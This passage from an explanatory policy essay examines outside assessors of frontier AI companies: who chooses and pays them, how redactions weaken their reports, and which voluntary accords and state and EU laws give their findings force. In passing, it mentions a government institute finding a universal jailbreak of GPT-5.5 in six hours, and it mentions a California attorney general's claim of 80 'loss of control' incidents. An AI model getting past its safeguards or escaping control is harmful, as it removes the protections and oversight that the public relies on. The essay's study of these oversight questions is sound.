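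This suggests that outsiders can be useful even if they never produce their own forecasts. They can read a company's forecast, ask to see the evidence and tell the public whether it supports the conclusion. A forecaster who knows that METR will check her reasoning has some protection against a manager who wants a more convenient number.

Charnock and colleagues proposed going a little further by having assessors ask technical staff whether today's alignment methods will still work in three, six and twelve months and, if not, whether replacements will be ready. Assessors would also examine whether alignment research is keeping pace with research that makes models more capable. The answers could inform decisions about how fast to proceed.

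If assessors asked several people privately, the answers would show whether the official forecast hides disagreement. Assessors who recorded those answers as probabilities could also score them later. Someone who visits for six weeks can't check a prediction about next year, so scoring works best with the continuous assessments that Charnock and colleagues recommend. But even a twelve-month horizon is short if some safeguards take nine months to build.

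### Who chooses the assessors and pays them

OpenAI and Anthropic each choose their own assessors. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who will work there and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is sensible because they will see valuable secrets. Its protocols for the programme also include disclosures of conflicts and cooling-off periods. But a company that chooses its assessors can avoid the ones it expects to be harshest.

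Direct payment is a smaller problem than it might seem. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR receives no funding from Anthropic or other AI companies and relies on individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI is paying for the computing power. That bill could be large, given what the Hugging Face investigation cost.

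Other assessors have closer ties to AI companies. Zvi thought Goodfire's role resembled contract work, and cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. Anthropic plans to use Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, to evaluate its models. Anthropic and Accenture have also each agreed to commit at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. With that much at stake, Accenture has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, even if Faculty's evaluators are careful.

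Access can influence an assessor who takes no money. An organisation that studies advanced AI needs access to it, and its staff and donors may value the organisation for having that access. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in 2027 on better terms, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the current review. Without being dishonest, either organisation might give the company it is assessing the benefit of the doubt on a close question, as an employee might before a promotion.

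Some critics compare private assessors to accounting firms, whose clients choose and pay them, and argue that only state regulation can solve the problem. A partial remedy would be for a public body to assign assessors to companies from an approved list, so that an assessor could publish a harsh report without losing its access to the industry.

### What happens after a bad report

Redactions can remove the most useful part of a finding without changing its conclusion. When METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested the risks of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked it to delete a reference to differences between a published paper and an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. METR had used the comparison to discuss whether OpenAI had followed METR's advice to set clear criteria for its capability thresholds. METR said its conclusions hadn't changed, but readers lost some evidence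 about how OpenAI revised an explanation of its thresholds.

Even a clear, early report can leave the decision to the company. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way past the model's defences against dangerous requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute couldn't verify the final version. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

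OpenAI changed the safeguards in response to the finding, but the institute had no power to make the company wait for a second test. Transluce's published terms don't give it that power either. Disputes about access or redactions go to OpenAI's executives and then to the SSC, and Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly. An unfavorable report can therefore reach people with power over a release, but they don't have to use that power.

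Charnock and colleagues propose ways to make an unfavorable report harder to ignore. A named senior employee would have to respond to it, and the company would publish which recommendations it accepted and a plan for carrying them out. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board or a similar body and, if those routes failed, eventually to the government.

### Voluntary promises and legal duties

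On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. OpenAI has described its embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro. The accord is voluntary and courts can't enforce it, so companies may commission more outside reviews because of it without having to act on the results.

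Laws in the European Union and some American states go further. The EU's code of practice generally requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. When an audit is compulsory, a company can't avoid scrutiny by not inviting assessors, but it may still choose the auditor.

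The Illinois audit would give an outside finding legal significance because failing to comply breaks the law. But the auditor checks compliance with a particular set of requirements, so a company whose framework met all of them could pass even if its forecast of next year's dangers was foolish. The audit will be most useful to long-horizon analysts if the company's framework contains specific promises about forecasting and the law requires the company to keep them.

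California also legislated on AI auditors in 2026. Standards for auditors can make their reports more credible, but a report has legal force only if another rule requires the audit or lets officials act on the findings. Under California's SB 53, for example, an outside assessor who finds that a large developer has broken its own published framework could give the state evidence for a penalty.

Outside findings may also matter in lawsuits. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Legal risk could make executives take warnings more seriously, but it could also make them less willing to share documents, because courts may be able to obtain material given to assessors. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on how to handle legal demands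 for this material.

None of these laws lets an outside assessor's finding stop a launch by itself. Amodei proposed something closer to that in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Anthropic had supported laws that mainly require transparency, including SB 53 and SB 315, but he argued that they were no longer enough. He wanted qualified third parties to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, a government agency could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or withdraw one already on sale, according to The Decoder. His example was the American aviation regulator, which inspects aircraft before they enter service.

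| Arrangement | Is an outside review compulsory? | What a bad finding could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Company programmes | No | Action by executives or directors, or public criticism |
| White House Accord | No | Much the same |
| EU code of practice | For companies that rely on the code | Questions or enforcement by EU officials |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Evidence that the company broke the law |
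| Amodei's proposal | Yes | A government order blocking or withdrawing the model |

With the power Amodei proposed, a government could have made OpenAI hold back GPT-5.5 until the institute had tested the final safeguards. The agency would need testers who could examine the final version quickly. Otherwise it would have to either delay the release for a long time or guess whether the safeguards worked. It would also have to set standards for catastrophic risk without the decades of accident records that aviation regulators have.

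The agency would test models that were nearly ready to sell, so forecasts would still be needed. But its tests could make executives more interested in those forecasts. Today, a forecaster who predicts that next year's model will be good at hacking can warn the chief executive mainly about harm to other people and to the company's reputation. If the agency could block that model, she could also warn him that he might have nothing to launch without nine months of work on safeguards.
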